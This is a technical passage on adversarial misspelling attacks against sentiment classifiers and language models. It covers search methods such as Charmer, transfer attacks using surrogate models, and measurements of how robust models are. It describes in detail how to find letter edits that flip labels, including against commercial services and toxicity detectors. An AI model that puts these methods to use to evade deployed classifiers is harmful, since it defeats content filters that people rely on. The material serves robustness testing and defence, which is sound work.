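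Computing the true minimum means running every version, which is easy for swaps but soon becomes impractical for shuffles. The nine-word review that begins "A triumph" allows 27 different adjacent swaps. If a first-letter shuffle may alter one word, there are 43,557 versions, most of them made by shuffling "beautiful" or "relentless". If it may alter two words, there are about 615 million more. At a thousand short texts a second, a classifier would need 44 seconds for the one-word versions and about a week for the two-word versions.

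Testers therefore use a greedy search. For two edits, Pruthi and colleagues find the single edit that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, keep it, and then try every allowed edit on the remaining words. This takes far fewer runs than trying all pairs, but it can miss a pair of edits that each have little effect alone. Suppose a classifier gives a review a positive score of 0.90 and labels reviews negative below 0.50. Shuffling word A lowers the score to 0.70, while shuffling B or C lowers it only to 0.80, because each of those two adjectives makes up for the loss of the other. The search keeps A, tries it with B and with C, reaches 0.55 both times and stops. It never tries B with C, which would have lowered the score to 0.45 and changed the label.

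Every failure that a search finds is real, but the search may miss others, so the accuracy it reports is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting character-level adversarial attacks*, built a faster greedy search called Charmer. It works on general typos and may insert, delete or replace any character:

1. Charmer puts a space at each position in the text, including the gaps between letters, and records how far this pushes the score towards a wrong label.
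2. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect. An SST-2 sentence has about 214 on average.
3. At each of these it tries every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion.
4. It keeps the most harmful edit and starts again, until the label changes or it has made ten edits.

A search for shuffles could save time in a similar way by deleting each word in turn and then using most of its tries on the words whose deletion changes the score the most.

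The gap between the reported accuracy and the true worst case depends on the number of edits. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran both Charmer and an exhaustive search on small classifiers that read single characters. With one edit, an SST-2 sentence had up to 33,742 versions, and the accuracy of one type of classifier was 48.81% under Charmer and 48.78% under the exhaustive search. With two edits, the exhaustive search ran out of time. Accuracy under Charmer was 30.70%, and the best lower bound the researchers could prove was 0.73%, so the true figure could be anywhere between them.

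A targeted search can also miss the worst case. Sun and colleagues chose words to misspell by calculating which ones most affected BERT's prediction. After ten typos, accuracy on SST had levelled off at 53.0%, because the method kept returning to words it had already misspelled. Choosing words at random lowered accuracy to 39.3%, so the first method alone would have overestimated worst-case accuracy by almost 14 points.

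### The number of tries

Results for a random search also need to include the number of tries per review. If each try independently has the same chance *q* of flipping the label, the probability that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Tries per review | Success if each try flips 1% | Success if each try flips 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
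| 200 | 87% | more than 99.9% |

The same classifier could have an attack success rate of 5% in one paper and 92% in another just because the second tester tried fifty shuffles of each text instead of one.

Some reviews are much easier to flip than others, so real tries are not independent. An average of 5% could also mean that one review in twenty flips under every shuffle and the rest never flip, so fifty tries would find no more than one. A graph of the success rate against the number of tries can distinguish these cases, which have the same average. If the curve is still climbing at the last try, the reported success rate depends mostly on how many tries the tester made.

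Failing to find a shuffle that changes the label is also weak evidence that none exists. If fifty random shuffles of a word all leave the label unchanged, up to about 6% of its shuffles could still change it, which for "beautiful" is more than a thousand spellings. Word-level models are the exception, because they treat every spelling that becomes UNK the same way, so one try covers them all.

### A control that deletes the word

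Shuffling a word's letters can change the label in two ways. The classifier may no longer recognize the word, so that the label depends on the rest of the review, or it may treat its fragments as evidence for the opposite sentiment. Comparing the label with the one the same review gets when the word is deleted helps to distinguish the two.

| Label after deletion | Label after shuffling | Likely explanation |
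|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | the classifier lost the word and needed it |
| right | wrong | the classifier misread the shuffled word |
| wrong | right | the classifier still recognised something of the word |
| right | right | the classifier didn't need the word |

The choice of defence depends on which explanation is more common. If most failures come from lost words, the defence has to recover the intended word, but if most come from misreadings, even replacing the misspelling with something neutral would help.

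"Beautiful" can be deleted in only one way but shuffled in 20,159, so a search will sometimes find a shuffle that changes the label when hardly any others do. To keep the comparison fair, the tester should compare deletion first with random shuffles of the same word, and only then with the worst shuffle. Deletion also leaves a gap in the grammar ("relentless and in its downbeat darkness"), which may affect the label by itself. Testing a second version with a neutral word in the gap shows whether it does. The table has to be read differently for negations, because deleting "not" reverses what the review says and the label should change. If "nto" changes the label as well, the classifier has treated the shuffled negation as if it were absent.

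### What random misspellings do

*Mischief* is still one of the few experiments to apply a random inner shuffle to classifiers at scale. De Wynter trained four transformer models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and XLNet) on GLUE tasks, including SST-2. The program shuffled each word of more than three letters in every text with probability *r*, set to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. For models trained on clean text, performance fell by almost 20% on average at *r* = 25%.

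The damage peaked at that lowest rate. De Wynter conjectures that a 25% rate supplies enough shuffled words to hurt the models but too few for them to learn from. That could explain a peak in models trained on shuffled text, but a model trained on clean text learns nothing from the test set, so more shuffled words should hurt it more. The peak may instead come from averaging tasks that use different measures, including accuracy, F1 and correlation. The 20% is also an average over tasks, not a result for sentiment.

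In *From Hero to Zéroe*, the damage does grow as the attack gets heavier. Eger and Benz attacked RoBERTa on three tasks, two of which involve classifying whole texts. One is inference, in which the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing is right about a third of the time. The other is detecting toxic comments, which is scored by the chance that the model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

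| Share of words attacked | Inference, inner shuffle | Inference, full shuffle | Toxic comments, inner shuffle | Toxic comments, full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 67.7% | 70.4% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 53.4% | 45.7% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 51.6% | 38.4% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

At 20%, the full shuffle, which moves even the first letter, harmed inference slightly less than the inner shuffle did, probably because part of its 20% went to words such as "of", which an inner shuffle can't alter. The inner shuffle's effect levels off above 50%, perhaps because few words long enough to shuffle remain.

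On toxic comments, the task closer to sentiment, the two shuffles' scores matched each other at both 20% and 50%. A first-letter shuffle would presumably have scored about the same, so moving the last letter may make little difference at these rates. The effect of shuffling also depended on the task. Shuffling half the words brought performance on inference most of the way down to chance, while the toxic-comment detector still ranked most pairs correctly. This may be because a long comment can contain several insults, any one of which is enough to mark it as toxic. By that reasoning, a one-sentence review with a single telling adjective should be more fragile than a long review that repeats its opinion.

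Both experiments date from 2020. Newer measurements on sentiment use typos or swaps instead of full shuffles. *UAT-LITE* (2026), which is mainly about making model confidence more reliable, tests BERT on SST-2 with random swaps at 5% of characters, or roughly five swaps in an average sentence. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.6%, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 6 to 13 points. The model was probably overconfident about the misspelled reviews, so low confidence may not be a reliable warning sign. The test used a single seed.

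Lighter noise has much less effect. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, gave about 200 short reviews to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, before and after adding minor typos such as "servce". The label stayed the same for 98.5% of the reviews, so about three changed. With so few changes, the true rate of change could be anything from 0.3% to 4%. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, cites experiments from 2021 in which artificial misspellings reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on sentiment by 30%. These results don't contradict one another, because the models, edits and amounts of noise all differ. Without those details, a tester can learn little from the statement that "typos reduce accuracy".

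### What chosen edits do

Pruthi and colleagues (2019) report the clearest figures for attacks that choose which letters to move. They trained four classifiers on SST and let an attacker make the most harmful swap of adjacent letters in each sentence, then a second swap in another word. They then repeated the attack, letting the attacker choose between swapping letters, dropping a letter, adding one or replacing one with a letter from a neighbouring key.

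| Classifier | Clean | One swap | Two swaps | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 79.2% | 64.3% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 53.6% | 42.9% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 63.9% | 52.3% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 64.1% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT begins eleven points more accurate than the word-level model. After one swap, their worst-case accuracies are almost the same, and after two, BERT is six points behind. The attack success rates after one swap are 29% for BERT and 19% for the word-level model, because BERT fell to about the same accuracy from a higher start. With two swaps, BERT's accuracy is below 50%. Random noise rarely pushes a two-label classifier that low, since even a model that can make nothing of the text will guess right about half the time, so accuracy well under 50%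 usually means that someone has searched for changes that cause errors.

Nearly every swap turns a word into UNK for the word-level model, so its 15-point loss is roughly the loss we would expect if an attacker could delete one word of four or more letters from each review.

These figures are also upper bounds for first-letter shuffles, because every adjacent swap is a possible first-letter shuffle and giving an attacker more options cannot raise worst-case accuracy. If an attacker may apply a first-letter shuffle to one word per review, this BERT's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 64.1%, and with two words it is at most 47.4%. We don't know how much lower the true figures are, or what share of the additional failures would come from shuffles too heavy for people to read.

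Charmer gives the attacker more freedom. It inserts, deletes and replaces characters, and needs two of these edits to swap neighbouring letters, so its results don't measure shuffling directly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran it on an undefended BERT with a clean accuracy of 92.43% on SST-2. It changed the label of every review that BERT had labelled correctly, using 1.47 edits on average, and a single edit was enough for 64.02%. When they barred it from altering first and last letters, words under four letters or the same word twice, and limited it to lower-case letters, it still succeeded on 96.65% of the reviews, averaging 1.86 edits.

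In the same experiments, the success rate depended greatly on the search method. Against that BERT classifier, the older attacks TextBugger and DeepWordBug succeeded on 68% and 81% of the reviews respectively, and the method of Pruthi and colleagues succeeded on 91%. A tester who used only TextBugger would have concluded that the classifier could withstand attack on almost a third of the reviews, although Charmer succeeded on every one of them.

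Much of the difference in damage between accidental typos and attacks comes from the choice of word. Sun and colleagues put one typo in each sentence of SST and varied only how they picked the word. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.7% with the word that least influenced the prediction, to 86.1% with a random word and to 69.0% with the most influential one. Even the random condition is partly adversarial, because their procedure tries the possible typos of the selected word until one changes the label.

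The gap between random and chosen edits is wider when the random edits are left entirely to chance. One accidental typo changed about 1.5% of DistilBERT's labels, whereas one edit chosen by Charmer changed 64% of BERT's correct labels. The classifiers and the permitted edits differ, but the number of tries could explain the gap without a large difference in robustness. At 1.5% per try, about 68 independent tries would reach 64%, and Charmer makes hundreds.

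All the targeted models are old. BERT appeared in 2018 and RoBERTa in 2019, and even the 2026 measurements use models from the same family. None of the experiments included a search for the worst first-letter shuffle of a review, so a tester who needs the worst-case result will have to measure it.

### Why reading letters can help and hurt

Results for character-aware models seem mixed. CANINE held up better than subword models under random letter replacements, but the character-only classifier in the table above has the lowest worst-case accuracy in every column.

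The two results are compatible because random tests measure the effect of an average misspelling, while searches measure the effect of the worst one. Suppose that turning an adjective into UNK changes a word-level model's label in 20% of reviews. A random shuffle then succeeds 20% of the time, and so does the best one. Now suppose that each shuffle has only a 2% chance of changing a character-aware model's label. That model looks ten times as robust in the random test. But each spelling is a new input, so if the chances are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred of them will succeed 87% of the time.

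The undefended results fit this explanation. A word allows only a few adjacent swaps but far more additions, since any letter can go into any gap inside it. The character-only model lost about 17 points to one chosen swap and 36 to one chosen addition. The word-level model lost 15 points to a swap and 19 to an addition, presumably because an added letter more often produces another real word, as when "heat" becomes "heart".

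The number of options may not be the only cause. Adding a letter could simply disrupt a character-level network more than moving one does. The character-only model was also the least accurate of the four on clean text, so more of its correct labels may have been only narrowly correct. The model that uses both words and characters offers a fairer comparison because its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the word-level model's. Its accuracy fell by 17 points with a chosen swap and 23 with an addition, a small difference.

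First-letter shuffles, like additions, offer many options. If the number of options is what matters, a search over first-letter shuffles should separate character-aware models from word-level ones much more than the adjacent swaps did. A tester choosing between the two kinds of model should therefore not rank them using a random test or a search restricted to adjacent swaps.

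## Whether a misspelling that fools one model fools another

A search for letter shuffles that fool a classifier may have to run it thousands of times, which an outsider often can't do. An attacker may instead search on a similar model, such as a free one, and send the misspellings that work to the real target. If "beuatiful" fools both models, the attack has *transferred*. Transfer also matters to a tester who wants to search on a small, fast model and reuse the results on a large one.

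Similar average accuracy losses don't show that attacks transfer between two models. Suppose both models label the same 1,000 reviews correctly, and random shuffling then makes each mislabel 100 of them. Both have lost ten points, but the 100 reviews could be the same for both models or completely different. If the failures are independent, both models will mislabel about ten of the same reviews.

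### Measuring transfer

The tester searches for misspellings on a *source* model and then tries them on a *target* model.

1. Label the clean reviews with both models and keep those that both get right. Otherwise, reviews that the target mislabels anyway will count as successful attacks.
2. Search for a shuffle of each review that fools the source.
3. Give the target exactly the same texts, with no further searching, and count the labels that flip.
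4. Shuffle the same words at random, several times per review, and count the flips again. Then do the same with randomly chosen words.

Here is an invented example. Both models label 820 clean reviews correctly, and the search fools the source on 400 of them.

| Text given to the target | Flipped labels out of 400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| shuffles found on the source | 120 | 30% |
| random shuffles of the same words | 72 | 18% |
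| random shuffles of randomly chosen words | 20 | 5% |

The transfer rate is 30%, with a margin of about ±4.5 points. Careless misspelling alone would have produced 5%. Choosing words that affect the source model's prediction adds 13 points, and choosing the order of their letters adds another 12. If the target is a word-level model, letter order should make little difference, because almost every shuffle of a word becomes the unknown-word token, UNK.

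An attacker who can't search on the target also has to account for the reviews on which the search failed. The search flipped only 120 of the 820 reviews (15%), so the tester should report this percentage too.

A copy of the source model, retrained from a different random start, is also a useful second target. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used such copies as a baseline in *Generating Universal Language Adversarial Examples by Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability*. If a shuffle doesn't fool even the copy, it probably exploits an accident of one training run.

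### What helps and hinders transfer

Models trained on similar texts tend to depend on the same words. Yuan and colleagues replaced the words of a news item with UNK one at a time and recorded how much the predictions of various classifiers changed. Most of the models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". In a film review, models would presumably depend on the sentiment words, so attacks on different models would often misspell the same words.

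An attacker can find many of these words from the training data alone. Yuan and colleagues measured how strongly each word in a set of film reviews was associated with each label, and used only those figures to choose synonyms that would push a review towards the wrong label. The replacements fooled their 63 models 79.0% of the time on average, compared with 92.0% for an attack that queried each model about 98 times per review. But the method could replace up to 30% of a review's words, and a related rule turns "average" into "mediocre", which changes the opinion as well as the wording. Still, an attacker could probably use the same kind of figures to choose which words to shuffle.

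Overlapping vocabularies also help a misspelling fool both models. If two word-level models both have "beautiful" in their vocabularies, any ordinary misspelling turns it into UNK in both. If the second model's vocabulary lacks "downbeat", misspelling that word changes nothing for that model, because it already receives UNK. Such gaps may seldom matter, since most vocabularies will include common sentiment words. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, attacked four word-level models with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words and found little difference between them.

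UNK can also occur more often under one label than another. In a collection of emails Gao and colleagues used, 70% of the unknown words occurred in spam, so a model could learn to treat UNK as a sign of spam. Two models trained on those emails would then tend to make the same mistake about a misspelled word. A tester can check for this by counting how often UNK occurs under each label in the training data.

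Subword models with the same tokeniser split a misspelled word into the same pieces, but each model learns its own embeddings, so those pieces can push one model towards "negative" and have no effect on another. Models with different tokenisers may also split the word differently.

Failures caused by losing a word should therefore transfer better than failures caused by misreading its fragments. If the target model's prediction also depends on the lost word, almost any shuffle of it may work, whereas a misreading may depend on one tokeniser's pieces and one model's embeddings. A search through thousands of letter orders is likely to find many such misreadings, so a very thorough search on the source model could even lower the transfer rate. Testers can use the deletion control from the previous section to compare the transfer rates of the two kinds of failure.

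### Transfer tests with misspellings

The earliest of these tests used DeepWordBug, Gao and colleagues' attack, to replace a letter in each of up to 30 words. The source and target models were all word-level LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. Some read in one direction and others in both, and their initial embeddings were either random or pretrained. Texts altered to fool one model reduced the others' accuracy from about 90% to between 20% and 50%.

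This is strong transfer, but the models are closely related, and 30 words is a lot in Amazon reviews that average 83. The edits replaced letters rather than shuffling them, but that should matter little here. When Gao and colleagues compared replacements, additions, deletions and swaps on a word-level model, all four did about the same damage per misspelled word, because nearly every misspelled word became UNK. First-letter shuffles of the same words should therefore transfer about as well between these models.

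Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested a more varied group of models in *TextBugger*. They altered texts to fool a simple linear model (logistic regression), a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. They then tried each set on the other two models, on Facebook's fastText and on commercial services from IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The TextBugger attack can swap two inner letters, delete a letter, replace one with a lookalike, put a space inside a word or substitute a similar word. The transfer results don't separate these edits, so they don't show how well swaps alone transfer.

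| Source | Film reviews from IMDB: success on source | Success on other models | Short film reviews (MR): success on source | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 14.5–24.8% | 92.7% | 18.3–39.5% |
| CNN | 90.5% | 20.0–31.4% | 82.1% | 19.1–31.1% |
| LSTM | 86.6% | 23.1–28.8% | 88.2% | 16.5–24.6% |

The paper doesn't say whether these rates exclude reviews that the target mislabels when clean, but they probably do. Microsoft's service mislabelled 32.5% of the clean MR reviews, yet only 17.7% of the texts made to fool the LSTM also fooled the service.

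Random edits to 10% of the words fooled the three source models on only 0.8% to 2.7% of the reviews, a much lower rate than the transferred texts achieved. But these random edits differed from the attack both in which words were changed and in how they were misspelled, so the comparison doesn't show whether the particular misspellings transferred or just the choice of words.

Direct attacks succeeded far more often than transferred ones. On the IMDB reviews, TextBugger fooled the Microsoft and Amazon services every time it could query them, whereas transferred texts fooled Microsoft's at most 31.4% of the time and Amazon's at most 25.1%. A classifier that resists misspellings found on another model may therefore still be easy to fool with a direct attack.

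A third test used only letter edits, including adjacent swaps. Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020), in *FastWordBug*, attacked a CNN and an LSTM on 200 IMDB reviews and conclude that the altered texts transfer successfully. Their clean accuracies suggest otherwise. Texts made against the CNN reduced its own accuracy from 87.0% to 13.0%, but the LSTM's only from 78.0% to 64.5%. Texts made against the LSTM reduced its accuracy to 21.0% and the CNN's only from 87.0% to 83.5%, a net loss of seven reviews. (The table of results doesn't say which model is the source, but under the opposite reading the LSTM would do better on attacked reviews than on clean ones.)

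These tests may disagree partly because the attacks stop at different points. DeepWordBug keeps misspelling words until it reaches its limit, even if the label has already changed. TextBugger and FastWordBug stop as soon as the source model mislabels the text, which can leave that model only just wrong and a slightly different model still right. A tester who wants to know how high the transfer rate could get should keep adding misspellings after the label first changes, up to the limit on altered words, and also report the rate for texts taken at that first change.

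### Which differences between models matter most

The 63-model study by Yuan and colleagues is the most systematic work on transfer between text classifiers, but both of its attacks replace whole words with synonyms rather than changing letters. PWWS chooses the replacements greedily, and GA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best versions found so far. The models included LSTMs, CNNs, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For each source model, the researchers took 500 altered texts that had fooled it and gave them to the other models.

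They then varied one feature of the models at a time and measured how far the transfer rate moved from the rate between two copies of the same model. With PWWS on film reviews, changing the input form (words, characters or subwords) moved it by 28.5 points on average. Changing the architecture moved it by 14.5 points, the initial embeddings by 11.4 and the number of layers by 4.5. The order was the same on news articles and with GA, although the largest effect with GA was only 4.9 points.

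The rates below show the effect of input form. The word-level models are those that began training with random embeddings.

| Source | Word-level target | Character-level target | BERT-family target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 46% | 21% | 17% |
| Character-level | 26% | 39% | 19% |
| BERT family | 35% | 33% | 40% |

Transfer also depends on direction, so a measurement in one direction can't replace one in the other. Texts that fooled BERT-family models fooled word-level models about twice as often as the reverse. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-family models rely on more words, which makes them harder to fool by changing a few. A tester who searches for misspellings on a word-level model may therefore underestimate how vulnerable BERT is.

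Some of the synonyms may have acted like misspellings. For several word-level models, replacing "Storage" with "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition" or "repositing" changed the prediction by the same amount, presumably because all four were outside the vocabulary and became UNK. So the high rate between word-level models probably applies to shuffles too. The other rates are less certain to apply, because character-level and subword models receive a synonym as a correctly spelled word but a shuffle as an unfamiliar string. If anything, input form should matter more for shuffles, because it determines what the model receives in place of the word, but the study can't confirm this.

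Yuan and colleagues averaged the outputs of a group of models, searched for replacements that fooled the average and tried them on models outside the group. These replacements transferred better than those found using a single model, though using more than six models added little. A tester who can't search on the deployed classifier could do the same with shuffles, using a group of models that take input in different forms.

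### Newer models

No transfer tests from 2025 or 2026 seem to use letter shuffles. The closest work, *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests "decision models", which choose among answers supplied with each request. It alters texts to fool one such model, Jev, and gives the same texts to five others. Two of the attacks, DeepWordBug and Charmer, edit letters, but the main transfer results combine them with attacks that replace words or rewrite sentences. An attack on a review also counts as successful if any altered version of the review works.

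The test included 50 reviews from SST-2. When the models chose between labels, the altered texts fooled Jev on 93.9% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, and the other five models on 64.6% to 77.6%. Lan and colleagues then counted only altered texts from which two outside language models could still recover the original label. Jev's rate fell to 73.5%, and the other models' rates fell to between 16.7% and 38.8%.

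The check removed about a fifth of the successes on Jev but at least half of those on every other model. A likely reason is that some edits really changed the sentiment, and such an edit should flip any competent model. Invalid edits would then inflate transfer rates more than they inflate the success of a direct attack. With shuffles, the equivalent is a word so scrambled that neither people nor models can recover it. The human check should therefore also cover a sample of the texts that transferred. (Language models are an imperfect substitute, since they may reject a misspelling that people can read.)

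### Whether models lose similar amounts

The best evidence on average losses comes from Tao and colleagues. They added noise to sentences and measured how well nine sentence-embedding models still judged similarity, as a share of each model's score on clean text. The spread between models (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 2.2% when they deleted words and 14.2% when they replaced letters at random. At a noise rate of 10%, the models kept 87% to 89% of their clean scores after word deletion, but only 51% to 63% after letter replacement.

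Models that shared a tokeniser had more similar losses. Under letter replacement, the spread was 5.6% among models with MiniLM's tokeniser and 8.6% among those with BERT's. Tao and colleagues conclude that tokenisers cause much of the variation between models. But models with the same tokeniser are often similar in other ways. The nine models include two sizes each of MiniLM, BGE and E5. Small groups also tend to show less spread by chance. Training also matters. When the researchers gave eight other networks the same short training, the spread under letter noise fell from 29.7% to 13.0%, although their tokenisers hadn't changed.

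The spread among the nine models was 19.4% for adjacent swaps, the edit closest to shuffling. Eighteen large language models varied less, with a spread of 4.8% under letter replacement and 2.0% under word deletion. Those figures measure changes in the models' next-token predictions, so they aren't directly comparable with the similarity scores.

These experiments suggest that a published accuracy loss poorly predicts the loss for a classifier with a different tokeniser, although none of them tested sentiment classification or checked whether the models failed on the same texts. A model with the same tokeniser and similar training should give a better estimate, but the tester still has to run the shuffled reviews through both models to see whether they fail on the same ones.

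## Large language models as sentiment classifiers

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far learned their task from thousands of labelled reviews. A large language model can classify sentiment without labelled reviews. Its developer has already trained it to predict the next token of almost any text, so the user only has to write a prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and add the review.

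The user can then get a label by comparing how probable each label is as the next token. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this with instructions placed before and after the review. If "positive" gets 0.30 and "negative" gets 0.12, the label is positive, and the 0.58 assigned to other tokens is ignored.

Alternatively, the model writes an answer and a program searches it for a label. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, used this method to sort requests to voice assistants and chatbots by what the user wanted. They allowed 20 tokens per answer and counted anything other than the right label as an error. One small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, got no requests right on one dataset because the working used up all 20 tokens.

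Comparing probabilities always gives a label and shows how close the decision was. A written answer may be "mixed" or a remark about the spelling, so the tester has to decide beforehand how to count such answers.

### Reading a word and labelling a review

A chatbot's ability to unscramble "blufituae" on request is fairly weak evidence of how it would label a review containing the word. In the request, the user states that the letters are out of order, and the model has room to write the answer. A model that has to reply with a label straight after the review has neither advantage. A model that can't make sense of "blufituae" may still label the review correctly because of another word, such as "triumph".

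Unscrambling has improved a great deal. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 single words with their inner letters scrambled, along with some solved examples. It recovered 15.1% of them. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, tested later models on 418 sentences from recent news. They used an inner shuffle, a first-letter shuffle and a shuffle of all the letters, and measured how much of the damage each model repaired:

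recovery rate = 1 − (total edit distance from original to recovered text) / (total edit distance from original to scrambled text).

Edit distance here counts letters rather than tokens. GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% for all three shuffles. The other models did worse as the shuffles became heavier, although the gaps between models were small for the inner shuffle. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 results aren't directly comparable, because one model was tested on single words and the other on sentences, which provide context.

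Cao and colleagues also tested whether models could answer questions about a scrambled passage without being asked to restore it. They compared the accuracy with that on the intact passage and on a version in which random letters replaced those of every word that could be scrambled. When all the letters of every word were scrambled, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the difference in accuracy between the intact and random-letter versions. Replacing a word's letters with random ones serves the same purpose as deleting the word from a review.

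Older models did much worse at this. Fully scrambling the letters within words lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on maths problems from 52.8% to 29.9%, but GPT-4's only from 66.9% to 64.2%. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and none of the tasks was sentiment classification.

Some models restore damaged text without being asked to. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of a set of maths problems. Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67.3% of its answers with its reasoning mode off, whereas Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, did so in only about 5%. Qwen solved about half of the problems it rewrote and a third of the others. The rewriting may not explain the whole difference, since easier problems may also be easier to rewrite. A classifier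 that is allowed to output only a label can't write out a cleaned version first.

### How a scrambled word regains its meaning

If the model doesn't write the word out, it has to connect "blufituae" with "beautiful" internally for the word to count towards the label. *Word Form Matters* proposes a measure of this connection, the Semantic Reconstruction Score or SemRecScore. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. At layer *L*, the score is the cosine similarity between the vector of the intact word, x_o, and the vector of the last piece of the scrambled word, x_s:

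SemRecScore(L) = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖).

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. It uses the last piece's vector because only that vector can combine information from the whole word.

The experiment tested three Llama models from 2024, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Every test word had at least ten letters and was a single token when spelled correctly. The researchers shuffled a run of letters covering 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the inside of the word. At 50%, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores to see how much the context helped.

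In the lowest layer, the scrambled word's vector was unrelated to the original's, even after a light scramble. The match improved from layer to layer. By the last layer it was nearly perfect for words with a quarter of their inner letters shuffled, but only about 0.5 for words with all of them shuffled. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the match for heavily scrambled words got worse again in the later layers. The paper suggests that large models may reinterpret such words as something unrelated.

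A high similarity score might not mean any effect on the model's output, so the researchers also compared the model's predictions of what came next after scrambled and intact words. When two scrambles of the same word differed a lot in severity, the one with the higher score nearly always led to predictions closer to those for the intact word.

Removing the context made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. The paper concludes that these models rely on word form where people would use context. But Llama models process text from left to right, so the words after a scrambled word can't affect its vector. Hiding those words could not change the score, although a later layer could still use them to choose the right label. The result is weaker evidence that the models don't use context than it first appears.

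The paper also looks at attention heads, the parts of a layer that set how much each token draws on the others. As scrambling increased, the last piece of a word drew more on the word's own pieces, and the same few heads accounted for much of this at every level of scrambling. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because the measure sums attention over all of a word's pieces and an intact word has only one. The researchers didn't switch the heads off to see whether the model needed them.

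In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, reducing Llama-3.1-8B's attention to unusual tokens lowered its accuracy on misspelled questions, by up to 31 percentage points on maths. The pieces of a misspelled word therefore seem to carry useful information about the original, and a defence that made the model ignore them would probably lower its accuracy further. Replacing about three damaged embeddings per problem with embeddings from the clean text raised accuracy on maths from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% without misspellings.

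None of this evidence covers a first-letter shuffle of a short adjective such as "great". The words in the SemRecScore experiment kept their last letters in place, and they were longer, which left much more of the original word to recognise.

### Random typos in newer models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from 2024 and 2025 in up to twelve languages. Their program imitates typing mistakes but leaves numbers unchanged. It adds, drops and replaces letters according to the keyboard layout, and swaps neighbouring letters only if a typist would type them with different hands.

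Of the tasks Zhao and colleagues tested, inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) is the closest to sentiment classification. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen3 models did almost as well on inference as they did with clean text. Even with seven typos per ten words, the OLMo 2 models' accuracy fell by less than ten points. Accuracy fell more in maths, where Qwen3 dropped from about 40% to 27% at the highest typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that simple classification is more robust than multi-step reasoning.

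That conclusion depends partly on how the loss of accuracy is measured. A model that guesses gets a third of the inference questions right but almost none of the maths problems, so its inference score can't fall as far. The paper's figures for one model, Gemma-3-4B, averaged over four languages, allow a rough correction. Going from one typo per ten words to seven reduced its inference accuracy from 55.8% to 43.2%. Since guessing would score 33.3%, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On maths, it kept 72% of its accuracy. Guessing scores 50% on a two-label sentiment test, so a small drop in accuracy there can mean an even larger loss of that advantage.

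*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports results for two models released in 2026, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B. The misspellings affect 10% of words and either replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swap two adjacent letters. The swaps can move the last letter, as in "meltde" for "melted". The paper's closest task to sentiment classification is answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

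| Model | Released | Yes/no, clean | Yes/no, replaced letters | Yes/no, swaps | Maths, clean | Maths, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 90% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 2026 | 88% | 77% | 87% | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning high | 2026 | 89% | 70% | 86% | 96% | 73% |

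On the yes-or-no questions, swapping letters harmed every model in the table less than replacing them, and it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only one to three percentage points. This is encouraging for light shuffles, but the smaller models still failed badly at higher rates. With swaps in 30% of words, Qwen3.5-9B answered 59.8% of the questions correctly, which is not far above guessing.

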